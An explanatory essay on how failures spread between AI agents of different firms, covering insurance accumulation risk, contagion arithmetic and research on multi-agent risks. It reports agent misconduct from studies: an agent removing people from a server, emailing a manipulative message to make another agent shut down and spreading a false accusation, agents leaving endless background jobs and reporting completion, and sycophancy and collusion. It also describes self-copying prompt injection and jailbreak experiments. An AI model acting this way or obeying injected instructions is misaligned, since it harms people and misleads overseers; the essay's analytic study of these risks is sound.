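# Collective resilience among AI agents: how failures spread and how shared minimum controls protect others

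## AI agents, insurance and the claim under examination

Collective resilience among AI agents is the capacity of many agents, belonging to different organisations, to keep one agent's failure from spreading to the others. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with little human supervision. Firms have begun to let agents answer customers, handle documents and write software, and some now let them deal with outsiders. When one firm's agent acts on the output of another's, a mistake can spread between firms. This is partly an insurance question, because a safeguard that stops the spread may protect other firms more than the one that pays for it.

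An invented case shows how one agent's mistake can harm other companies. One night, a screw supplier's purchasing agent misreads 800 kilograms of steel wire as 800 tonnes and places the order on a trading platform. The wire mill's sales agent accepts it, sets aside most of the month's output and raises its price for everyone else. A haulier's agent books 32 lorries and drops several smaller jobs to free them. A furniture maker's purchasing agent, which tracks wire prices, responds to the increase by buying three months' stock at the new price. In the morning, someone at the screw supplier notices the mistake and cancels the order for a modest fee. By then, the haulier has lost customers and the furniture maker has overpaid for its wire.

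A rule requiring a human signature on any order above ten tonnes would have prevented all of this, with a small expense and some delay. But the supplier lost only the cancellation fee, so it had little reason to adopt the rule. The firms that would have benefited greatly from the rule had no say in whether the supplier adopted it.

### What an AI agent is

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a report on how insurers could cover AI agents. It defines agents as systems that receive general instructions in ordinary language, form plans and take consequential actions, such as placing orders, moving funds and modifying software, with little or no human oversight. Each agent is built around a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text.

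Such a model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes three steps in this loop. The system plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools it has, and observes the outcome, then repeats the steps. The model does the planning. A layer of software around it, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back in. Further software gives the model access to particular tools, services and memory. Under this definition, a system without the loop is not an agent, even if it answers questions well.

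The results that come back into the loop may include another agent's output. If that output is wrong, the agent will base its next plan on the error. The harness is a natural place for approval checkpoints, so it would probably enforce the ten-tonne rule in the invented case.

Few deployers, the organisations that use agents, train the underlying model themselves. Most rent one from a foundation model provider, a company whose general-purpose model many deployers' agents run on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 per cent of deployments, according to market figures that Trout and colleagues cite. Thousands of agents that never communicate with each other may therefore share a component.

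### How agents of different firms come to interact

The simplest meeting place is a marketplace or platform where several firms' agents trade under common rules. Agents also meet through shared tools, such as a document, calendar or codebase that both can read and change, and on the open web, where nobody sets the rules and an agent may not know what it is dealing with. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link. In the invented case, a price linked the furniture maker's agent to the screw supplier's, though the two exchanged no messages.

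A firm can also end up in such a network without choosing to. Suppose it builds a customer-service agent for human customers, and one customer sends their own agent instead. The firm's system now includes an agent that the firm neither designed nor controls, and safeguards built for human customers may not suit it. Reid and colleagues warn that deployers can easily fail to notice that they are in this position.

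AI agents deal with one another less than talk of an "agent economy" might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations seldom connected agents to one another on purpose. The agents that dealt with outsiders mostly had narrow jobs and strict limits, and often only one was active at a time. Because the researchers spoke to only a selection of firms, their findings can't show how many organisations connect agents, but they are evidence against treating the screw order as typical of trade today.

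Forecasts, by contrast, predict widespread use of agents. Trout and colleagues cite a prediction by Gartner, a research and consulting firm, that agents will handle 90 per cent of purchasing between businesses by 2028, worth more than $15 trillion. They also cite estimates that the market for agents themselves will be worth between about a hundred billion dollars and several trillion by 2030, a range too wide to be much use for planning. For now, the argument about linked failures is largely about an economy that people expect, and it should be examined on that basis.

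### What insurance does, and where it strains

Under an insurance policy, the policyholder pays a fixed price, the premium, and the insurer pays for certain losses if they happen. The insurer can afford this because it pools many policies, but pooling works well only when the losses are independent, meaning that one firm's accident doesn't make another's more likely.

A made-up example shows how important that condition is. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance per year of an accident that costs $1 million. The insurer should expect 100 accidents a year, or $100 million in claims. If the accidents are independent, the standard deviation (a measure of how much the yearly count varies around its average) is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 accidents. An insurer that charges each firm $12,000 collects $120 million. Ignoring the insurer's own expenses, claims exceed that amount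 in about two years out of a hundred.

If each firm's odds stay the same but the accidents are linked, so that nothing happens for 99 years and every firm has its accident in the hundredth, average claims are still $100 million a year. But the bad year costs $10 billion, which is more than eighty years of premiums. Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one event, or several linked events, will cause losses on many of their policies. Trout and colleagues point out that when a single loss can be far larger than everything else on an insurer's books, selling more policies stops helping, because each one adds exposure to the catastrophe faster than it adds premium to pay for it.

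Insurers commonly protect themselves with policy limits, which cap what they will pay; exclusions, which remove a type of loss from the contract; and reinsurance, which passes part of their premiums and losses to another company. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently limit AI accumulation risk by capping policies at tens of millions of dollars and excluding large outages at model providers. In cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as data breaches and ransomware, insurers pass about half of all premiums to reinsurers.

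Much AI risk is insured under contracts that don't include these defences. An older liability or cyber policy may not mention AI but still oblige the insurer to pay when an agent does damage. Insurers call this silent cover, as opposed to affirmative cover, which names AI losses and prices them. Trout and colleagues, citing the broker Aon, put over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in silent cover as of March 2026. Under silent cover, the parties may need a court to decide whether the screw supplier's ordinary liability policy pays the haulier for its lost customers.

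Limits, exclusions and reinsurance all settle who bears a loss. None of them would have kept the false order from reaching the mill.

### The claim

Preventing the order is a different matter, which two terms from economics help explain. An externality is an effect of someone's action on people who had no part in the decision. Some externalities are good. A flu jab, for example, protects the person who has it and also the colleagues that person would otherwise have infected, who paid nothing. A public good is something that people can use without paying and that one person's use does not diminish, such as a street lamp. Some people will buy the jab for their own sake, though fewer than would be best for everyone, whereas each resident may wait for another to pay for the lamp, so that nobody buys it.

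The ten-tonne rule has a positive externality. Research into which spending limits work for purchasing agents would be closer to a public good, at least if the results were free to everyone.

Trout and colleagues combined these ideas in July 2026 as part of a case for cooperation among insurers. They argue that agents fail in ways that resemble two older risks, car collisions and spreading fires. Agents can collide when they make faulty transactions with each other. One agent's failure can also spread to others across organisations, as fire spreads from house to house in what fire insurers call a conflagration. Effective remedies for both older risks were often coordinated, such as automatic emergency braking and municipal fire codes, and no single policyholder captures the full benefit of such remedies. Trout and colleagues give the example of a fire-resistant roof, which also protects the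 neighbours' houses.

An insurer may cover many of the parties that one AI agent's failure could harm. When one policyholder's controls stop a failure from spreading, the insurer avoids paying the others' claims, so it has a reason to promote good controls that no single policyholder has. But rival insurers cover the remaining parties, and they benefit from safety research they didn't fund and from controls that other insurers' policyholders adopt. Trout and colleagues therefore hold that competitors still need some coordination, both to pay for the research and to get policyholders to adopt its findings.

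The invented case shows a weakness in the comparison with fire. A house that catches fire from its neighbour burns in the same way, but the furniture maker's agent reacted sensibly, without malfunctioning, to a price that was based on a mistake. If many linked losses happen this way, checking each agent for faults will miss them.

The whole argument takes up one paragraph in a long report. It leans on analogy, and at the step about benefits that no single policyholder can capture, the only source it cites is an earlier paper by Trout himself. It is better to treat it as a hypothesis and take it apart. For the conclusion to hold, five things need to be true:

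1. Failures spread from agent to agent. If the big losses come mostly from a common cause, such as a defect in a model that thousands of agents share, then a firm's own safeguards may do little for its neighbours and the fire comparison loses most of its force.
2. A safeguard at one firm lowers losses at firms that lack it. This can fail even where trouble does spread. A burglar alarm may just send the burglar next door.
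3. Suitable controls exist, which means measures that work, that a firm can afford and that an outsider can verify. Trout and colleagues themselves guess that no more than fifty people worldwide study emergent failures among many agents full-time, which is a thin base for a building code.
4. Insurers gain by promoting these controls. They would pay for research, inspections or discounts, and would need to recover the money from lower claims on policies they themselves had sold. An insurer with a twentieth of the market might recover very little.
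5. Competing insurers can coordinate. Trout and colleagues concede that the default pulls the other way: new lines of insurance reward companies that keep their data to themselves, and competition law hinders agreement on minimum requirements.

Failures might spread, and one firm's safeguards might protect others, even if insurers do not profit from promoting those safeguards. There would then still be a case for shared controls, but regulators would have to promote them instead.

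### Who is making it

Cristian Trout, the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The company develops and maintains AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that firms can be certified against. The paper compares AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks, and a note in the comparison section discloses the conflict of interest. The note says three of the authors work for the company, but the title page lists four.

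The paper's 37 authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, academics from universities including Stanford, Oxford and Edinburgh, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the title page, authors other than Trout do not necessarily agree with every claim, and authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer. The co-authors from outside the company reviewed the comparison of standards for accuracy and fairness but take no position on the merits of AIUC-1.

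That comparison is even-handed enough to call AIUC-1 rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target". But the commercial interest extends beyond the comparison. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognise certain standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. A company that maintains such a standard would gain if insurers did this, and the insurers and brokers among the authors would gain from a larger market. None of this makes the argument wrong, and people who understand AI insurance tend to work in it. But evidence from people without a commercial interest should count for more on whether good controls exist and whether insurers profit from promoting them.

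## How failures in separate AI agents become linked

Suppose the purchasing agents of fifty manufacturers all order far too much steel wire on the same morning. Three different causes could produce this, and an insurer would receive much the same fifty claims from each. The agents may all run on one model that its provider changed overnight. One agent may have misread a stock figure and posted the wrong number to a shared market feed, which the other forty-nine used to plan their orders. Or every agent may have read everything correctly, seen the price rising and bought early to beat the rise, which pushed the price up further.

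If the model changed, the fifty failures have a common cause, which is a shared component or outside event that makes many agents fail at once without any of them passing the failure on. The wrong stock figure is contagion, because a failure passed from one agent to others through their interaction. The buying spree is a harmful interaction, in which each agent did what its deployer wanted but their combined actions caused the damage.

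Failures have a common cause if the agents would have failed even without any connections between them. If cutting the connections would have prevented the trouble, it is either contagion or a harmful interaction. It is contagion if it spread from an agent that did something its own deployer would call a mistake, given what the agent knew, and a harmful interaction if no agent did. By this test, the screw supplier's misread order was contagion, even though the furniture maker's agent made no mistake of its own.

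The fire comparison is weakest for the changed model, because a firm that caps its own orders protects only itself. If a firm's agent checks figures before posting them, the check protects everyone who reads the feed. In the buying spree, one firm that holds back slightly reduces the pressure on the price, though a pause across the whole marketplace would reduce it far more.

### When no agent fails

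Harmful interaction is the hardest of these to picture because nothing has broken. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such cases by what the agents are trying to achieve.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In a small driving experiment in the report, one model learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another learned to pull over to the left, as in India. Following these conventions, the two models together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

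Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any case where agents with different goals reach a result that they could have improved for at least one of them without making the others worse off. They give the mild example of a personal assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If everyone's assistant did this, nobody could get a table and half the tables would be empty.

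Collusion is cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete, as when two sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more capable.

A feedback loop can produce any of these. It occurs when a system's output becomes part of its input, so that each round strengthens or weakens the next. In the buying spree, orders raise the price, which brings more orders. Automated agents can go through many such rounds before a person checks on them.

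Harmful interaction between agents is also awkward to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some of the products cover "AI Model Error" or "AI Agent Failure". A policyholder whose agent made sensible purchases during a price spiral might struggle to show that either had occurred.

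### Three hard cases

In 2025 OpenAI altered GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, to make it more agreeable. It reversed the change a week later because many people found the result sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing some users' delusions. Trout and colleagues cite the episode as an example of a flaw that reaches every application built on one model. Such failures have a common cause, here the provider's change to the model. No agent passed the flaw to another, so cutting the connections between agents would not have stopped it.

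However, such an update could lead to contagion. An overly agreeable accounts agent might approve a doubtful invoice, and an agent at another firm, running on an unaffected model, might ship goods because of the approval.

A shared weakness can also help an attack spread between agents. Prompt injection hides instructions in material an agent will read, and some versions tell the agent to copy those instructions into its own output. Trout and colleagues classify these self-copying instructions as a weakness common to the technology, separate from failures that emerge between agents. This seems only partly right. The agents share the weakness, but the instructions still have to reach each new victim, and a filter between two firms could stop them.

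The Bing Chat loop of early 2023 is a less clear case. Users of Microsoft's chatbot coaxed it into playing an "evil" character and posted the results on social media. The chatbot could search the web, so it found those posts and used them as context in later conversations, where the character became easier to bring out. Trout and colleagues, citing a blog post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, call this an apparent feedback loop and treat it as an early example of failures that emerge between agents. But the character was already a failure in the first conversation, since Microsoft had not asked for it. What followed looks more like one system's failure spreading between its conversations through people's posts.

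In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume ran at almost eight times its level at the same time the day before. High-frequency trading programs took part in a loop in which falling prices led to further sales. As far as anyone knows, the programs worked as designed, which makes the crash the standard example of harmful interaction. However, Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found the programs did not start the crash, though they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. They also note that programs may sell together because they follow the same signal with similar strategies, in which case the signal is a common cause of their sales.

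So the three categories work better for classifying mechanisms than events. To learn what would have reduced a loss, an insurer has to identify which mechanism caused most of the damage, and that mechanism may differ between the first hour and the second.

### How much agents share

The best-documented way for agents' failures to share a cause is through the small number of companies that supply their models. The figure of over 80 per cent for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google comes largely from surveys by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put the three companies' combined share of enterprise use at 77 per cent. The firm's full-year report put it at 88 per cent, according to Aigazine, a news site. Dataconomy, another news site, points out that Menlo Ventures is a major investor in Anthropic, the company it ranks first.

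Other counts give different rankings. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* puts OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models at 56 per cent, and also reports the shares chief information officers expected for 2026.

| Source and measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, enterprise use, mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% |
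| Menlo Ventures, enterprise use, full-year 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| EMARKETER, share expected for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | 89% |

The three companies' combined share is steadier than their individual shares. In one exception, Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring applications built on language models, found that the combined share on its own platform fell by about 14 percentage points in the year to September 2025, as its users took up specialised, open-source and regional models. Langfuse's customers are developers who choose their own tools, and they may not resemble large firms.

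These figures measure spending or which models companies use, not the number of agents, and a company may use a model mostly for drafting emails. Trout and colleagues themselves say that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents depends on the same three providers. "Over 80 per cent of deployments" is therefore a reasonable guess based on a related market, and it is less certain than it sounds.

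Besides models, agents can share cloud providers, development tools and legal rules. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 60 per cent of cloud computing, according to a Statista chart that Trout and colleagues cite. Two firms that choose different models may still both lose their agents if one data-centre region goes down. Security researchers found a weakness in Agentforce, a Salesforce product for building agents, that could have leaked customer records from every agent built with it. An appeal ruling that widens liability for AI mistakes would raise the expected losses of thousands of policyholders on the same day.

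Several facts make this less alarming. Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup ready with another provider, and that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses. Providers can also fix a flaw quickly for everyone who uses the model. Developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, so losses from a hidden flaw have less time to build up than losses from asbestos did. So far, attacks on weaknesses common to nearly all agents have only been demonstrations and have not caused a major loss.

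Backups help most with outages, which are easy to notice. When a model keeps running but gives wrong answers, someone has to spot the errors before anyone switches to a backup. A mass switch could also overload the second provider, so Trout and colleagues want standard ways of spreading the demand. EMARKETER reports that 81 per cent of chief information officers now have three or more model families in testing or production, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. But a firm that uses one model for code and another for customer service depends on both and may have no backup for either. A channel that delivers quick repairs to everyone can spread a mistake just as quickly, as happened with CrowdStrike's faulty security update in 2024.

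Leung and colleagues conclude that dependence on a few models is the only new obstacle to insuring AI. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but can't readily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers. Kalinich is also one of Trout's co-authors, so his view is not fully independent of Trout's.

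### Whether different models make different mistakes

A firm that keeps a second provider in reserve assumes that the two providers' models will fail in different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined this assumption in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

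When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face set and 60 per cent of the time on Helm. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 12.7 per cent of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions offer ten options, and a third of the time on Helm, where there are four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm.

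Shared origins explain some of the agreement. On the Hugging Face set, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more. But more accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even across different companies and architectures. Kim and colleagues cite a separate study from the same year, by Goel and colleagues, that reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, though the two have no publicly stated connection.

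A firm that has one model check another can miss errors that both models make. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that a grader tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, particularly those from its own company.

They also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of the gap exists because certain applicants didn't suit the job and any competent recruiter would have rejected them.

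The exam results also need careful interpretation. Random choice is a low baseline, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and human candidates choose the same ones. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens. Two excellent models may share nearly all their errors and still fail together less often than two poor ones, because they seldom fail. The study still undermines the assumption that a different brand name makes a model an independent source of judgement.

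### Why a little correlation ruins pooling

Leung and colleagues list six conditions that make a risk insurable, one of which is that losses are independent. Some arithmetic shows how easily this condition fails.

Let an insurer hold n policies. Each policy's yearly loss has a standard deviation of s, and every pair of policies has a correlation of r, a number that is 0 when the losses are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total loss, which is the square of its standard deviation, then has two parts. The policies' own variances add up to n × s². Each policy also moves with each of the others, which adds n × (n − 1) × r × s². Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy:

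s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

As the insurer sells more policies, the second term under the root shrinks, but the r before it stays the same. With 10,000 policies and no correlation, the average loss has a deviation of 1 per cent of s. With a correlation of 0.05, the deviation is about 22 per cent of s, and it barely changes even at a million policies. Pooling 10,000 policies with that correlation reduces the deviation about as much as pooling 20 independent ones.

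Even a correlation of 0.05 between firms can expose an insurer to very large losses. In the earlier example, 10,000 firms each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million accident, and the insurer collected $120 million a year. Suppose each firm's chance is about 0.5 per cent in 19 years out of 20, and about 10.7 per cent in the twentieth, when something goes wrong with a component they share. The long-run average is still 1 per cent, and the correlation between any two firms is 0.05. The insurer pays about $49 million in a good year. In the bad year it pays about $1.07 billion, nearly nine years of premiums, even though almost nine in ten firms have no accident.

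An insurer could easily see a run of ten good years and conclude that it was charging too much.

Kim and colleagues' figures of 42 and 60 per cent are not suitable values for r, because they describe matching exam answers, whereas r describes losses in dollars, which depend on much else. The correlation of losses from AI agents is unknown. The formula also assumes the same r for every pair of firms, though r is presumably higher for two firms using the same model than for two using different models. An insurer can therefore reduce its risk somewhat by limiting how many of its customers depend on each provider.

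The same correlation can also have different causes. An r of 0.05 can arise because firms share a model or because a failure spreads from firm to firm. An insurer may not be able to tell which from claims records alone, and only in the second case could one firm's precautions stop the failure from spreading to others.

### How a failure spreads

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R. For AI agents, R is the average number of other agents that one failed agent passes its failure to. It equals the number of contacts an agent has while failing, multiplied by the chance that a contact passes the failure on.

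If an agent's wrong output reaches five other agents before anyone corrects it, and each has a 0.3 chance of acting on the error and passing it along, then R, the average number of new failures caused by each failure, is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. A hundred such failures lead to 150 more, then 225, then about 340. If each agent has only two contacts, R is 0.6, and a hundred failures lead to 60 more, then 36, then about 22. That outbreak ends at around 250 agents, including the original hundred. The threshold is R = 1, below which an outbreak dies out by itself, even if the first few steps look alarming.

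The number of contacts depends on how long an error goes uncaught. If an agent deals with ten others an hour, catching its error after an hour instead of 30 minutes raises its contacts from five to ten, which doubles R. The same mistakes can therefore put a network of busy agents above the threshold but leave a slower network of people below it.

An outbreak with an R above 1 doesn't reach everyone, because failing agents increasingly contact agents that have already failed. Call the final share of agents reached z. Each failed agent passes the failure to R others on average, so by the end each agent in the population has had an average of R × z chances to catch it. If those chances fall at random, the probability of escaping all of them is exp(−Rz), where exp is the exponential function. The agents that escape are also the ones left over, 1 − z. The share reached must therefore satisfy:

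z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

For R = 1.5 the solution is about 0.58, so the failure reaches about 58 per cent of the agents. It reaches about 31 per cent for R = 1.2 and about 80 per cent for R = 2. Near the threshold, a small change in R greatly changes the share of agents affected.

These shares apply only if the outbreak takes off. Even when R is 1.5, an outbreak can die out early, because the first failed agent may happen not to pass the failure on. If the number of agents that each one infects varies at random around 1.5 (in a Poisson distribution), an outbreak that starts from a single agent dies out early about 42% of the time. A firm could see several failures die out this way and wrongly conclude that R was well below the threshold.

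The calculation assumes that every agent is equally likely to deal with every other. It also assumes that nobody repairs the agents or warns the rest while the failure is spreading, and that agents that recover don't catch the same failure again. Real agents interact in clusters, on particular platforms and supply chains, which would usually slow or contain an outbreak. A software repair might end one in an afternoon, but an attacker can reword a malicious instruction and start another.

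The five contacts and the 0.3 chance are invented. Trout and colleagues list the connections between agents, and the traffic over them, among the things nobody tracks, so nobody can yet estimate R reliably for agents in ordinary commerce. R may well be below 1 in most places today, because firms rarely connect their agents on purpose.

### Hubs and dense connections

The average number of contacts understates how easily a failure can spread when a few agents have far more contacts than the rest. In a group of a thousand agents, 990 might deal with 4 others each, and 10, such as the buying agents of large retailers, might deal with 104 each. The average is still 5 contacts. But an agent with 104 contacts is 26 times as likely to receive a failure as one with 4, and will then expose 26 times as many others. The agents that the failure reaches early on have 24.8 contacts on average.

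So R rises above 1 once the chance of passing the failure on exceeds about one in 25, instead of one in five. Errors that would die out in an even network can keep spreading through the hubs.

In the same example, if the chance of passing on the failure is 5 per cent, just above the new threshold, an outbreak that takes off ends up reaching around 40 per cent of the hubs but only about 2 per cent of ordinary agents. Hubs make it easier for a failure to persist, but that does not mean it will reach every agent. Insurers can start by examining the hubs.

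Hammond and colleagues describe foundation models as hubs because so many agents depend on so few of them. In this report's terms, a shared model is mostly a common cause of failure, because a fault in one agent does not usually spread through the model to its other customers. Hubs could also form among the agents themselves. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems may come to prefer dealing with other AI systems over people, because the other systems answer faster or cost less, and could end up more central than anyone intended.

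More connections can make a network safer or more dangerous, depending on the size of the shock. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi showed this in 2015 for banks that owe one another money. In a simplified example, 20 firms can each absorb a loss of 10. A firm that loses more than that fails, and the firms connected to it share the excess equally. If one firm loses 100 and all 20 are connected to one another, the other 19 lose less than 5 each and survive. If the firms are connected only within separate groups of four, the other three in the failed firm's group lose 30 each and the whole group fails.

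If the one firm loses 300 instead, the fully connected network spreads the excess of 290 across the other firms, at about 15 each, and all 20 firms fail. In the network of small groups, four firms fail and the other 16 are unaffected. With the smaller loss, the small groups also lost four firms, but the fully connected network lost only one.

Some failures of AI agents behave like those debts. If the wire mill can't deliver, a shortage shared among fifty buyers hurts each of them less than one shared between two. But much of what agents pass to each other is information, which isn't diluted when more agents receive it. A wrong stock figure is just as wrong for the fiftieth reader as for the first, and a malicious instruction is copied whole. For such failures, extra connections mainly add contacts and raise R, unless the agents use them to compare reports from several independent sources.

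## Evidence that failures pass from one AI agent to another

One agent's failure spreads to another only if it has a path to the second agent and the second agent acts on what arrives. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models harmful behaviour among agents as an epidemic, treats these conditions separately, but much of the evidence covers only one of them. Laboratory tests usually provide the path and measure how often agents act on what reaches them. They can show that agents are susceptible, but not how often an agent in real use would receive such a message.

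### Instructions that copy themselves

The first demonstrations date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues claimed that a single image could jailbreak a million agents (make them ignore their safety training) "exponentially fast", though the million agents existed only in a simulation. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that one compromised agent can infect others through their ordinary messages, and that those agents then infect more. These papers established that the mechanism can work, but not how today's models respond to it.

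*AgentWorm* (March 2026) used relay chains, in which one agent tries to pass a malicious instruction to a second, the second to a third, and so on for up to five steps. The researchers ran ten chains under each condition and calculated an R between 2.0 and 4.2, well above the threshold of 1.

But that R was calculated rather than observed, on the assumption that each agent has five contacts. The figures therefore imply a chance of roughly 0.4 to 0.84 of passing the instruction on at each contact. With two contacts, R would be between 0.8 and 1.7, and with one it would always be below 1. Ten chains are also too few for a precise estimate. If eight succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent.

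On the other hand, an infected agent in these tests was more persistent than a person with flu, because the instruction survived from one session to the next and an agent that failed to infect a contact could try again later in different words. If each attempt independently has a 0.3 chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 66 per cent. A test that allows only one attempt per contact would therefore understate the danger.

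*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) comes closer to measuring R. In its experiments, agents running on current models interacted for about 50 time steps, and the researchers could count infections directly because they traced which agent had infected which.

Even with a full record, an average over all infected agents can be misleading. An outbreak that starts with one agent and ends with 20 contains 19 transmissions, so the average is 0.95 per agent however fast the outbreak grew. This average includes the last agents infected, which had no time to pass the infection on. The researchers therefore calculated R separately for agents infected in the first 15 steps and in steps 16 to 30.

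They found that a few agents did most of the spreading. Among agents infected by step 30, which still had about 20 steps left, 43 per cent infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth accounted for 62 per cent of further infections. Epidemiologists call this superspreading, and it affects how often an outbreak dies out by itself. They describe the unevenness with a number k, which is small when a few agents do most of the spreading. If q is the chance that an outbreak from a single agent dies out early, then:

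q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

When k is very large, this gives the same result as the earlier example, in which an outbreak with an R of 1.5 died out early 42 per cent of the time. With the same R and an invented k of 0.5, about 77 per cent of outbreaks die out early. The average is unchanged, so the outbreaks that survive tend to grow faster. A firm that judged the danger by how many outbreaks died out early would be even more likely to underestimate it.

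The longest chain of infections occurred in a run with Kimi-K2.6, one of the less susceptible models, where 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single starting agent. A model that usually resists infection can evidently still spread it through a long chain of agents if there are enough agents and time, so a short test on a few agents may make the model look safer than it is.

As in the relay chains, the experimenters decided which agents could meet. For every model, the typical gap between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was ten time steps, but this mainly reflected how often the schedule gave agents a turn, so it can't be used to estimate how fast a real outbreak would spread. The infection was also designed to spread, which makes the experiment a poor guide to how an accidental error, such as a misread order for steel wire, would pass between agents.

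### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents more freedom, with email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared a chat server, and the other two ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

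One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a constitution for the server, kept the ability to edit it, and then added harmful rules. Ash removed people from the server and sent another agent a manipulative email intended to make it shut down. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash also shared it with an agent called Jarvis and explained how it worked, although nobody had told it to. The harmful rules could therefore pass from one agent to another, but Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis acted on them, so the second condition for contagion is unmet.

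Cruder attempts to spread harmful instructions failed. A researcher tried to get an agent to publish a disguised message telling other agents to leak information and spread false news. The agent decoded the message and refused to pass it on, and it refused again when the same instructions arrived in a picture. Ash may have been easier to fool because it had helped to write the rules, but this is only a guess based on one case of each kind. Shapira and colleagues warn against reading much into a failed attack. Several of them failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded.

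That trick also showed that one agent can reach many people in a single step. Posing as Ash's owner, a researcher accused an invented person of planning violence and told Ash to spread the accusation. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes people were writing to ask about it. Ash's attempt to post to other agents failed only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

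### Mistakes without an attacker

All of these cases involved attackers. Whether an honest mistake can spread matters more for ordinary trade, but the evidence on this is weaker than some accounts suggest.

Trout and colleagues list several signs of trouble on social networks for AI agents, including that agents talked and worked together for at least nine days without human oversight. Their source is *Agents of Chaos*, and the conversation took place on the researchers' own server. A researcher had told two agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. Over nine days they produced about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. They also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, and one of them set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. This wasted computing resources, but no failure passed from one agent to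 the other.

Three earlier attempts to start a loop had gone differently. In one, an agent checked its files for about three minutes, found them stable and stopped. In another, the agent created two background programs with no end point and reported that it had finished. In the third, one of two agents in a conversation mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. After about six minutes it cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation. Shapira and colleagues ran all four tests because two agents had earlier appeared to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner had panicked and taken one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages.

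In another, more troubling case from the study, two agents rightly judged a message to be a scam, but confirmed this only by agreeing with each other. Agents on the same server ran on the same model, so one agent's agreement added little to the other's judgement. If both had wrongly trusted the message, their agreement would have looked just as convincing. Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, which suggests that a second opinion from another company's agent would help less than one might hope.

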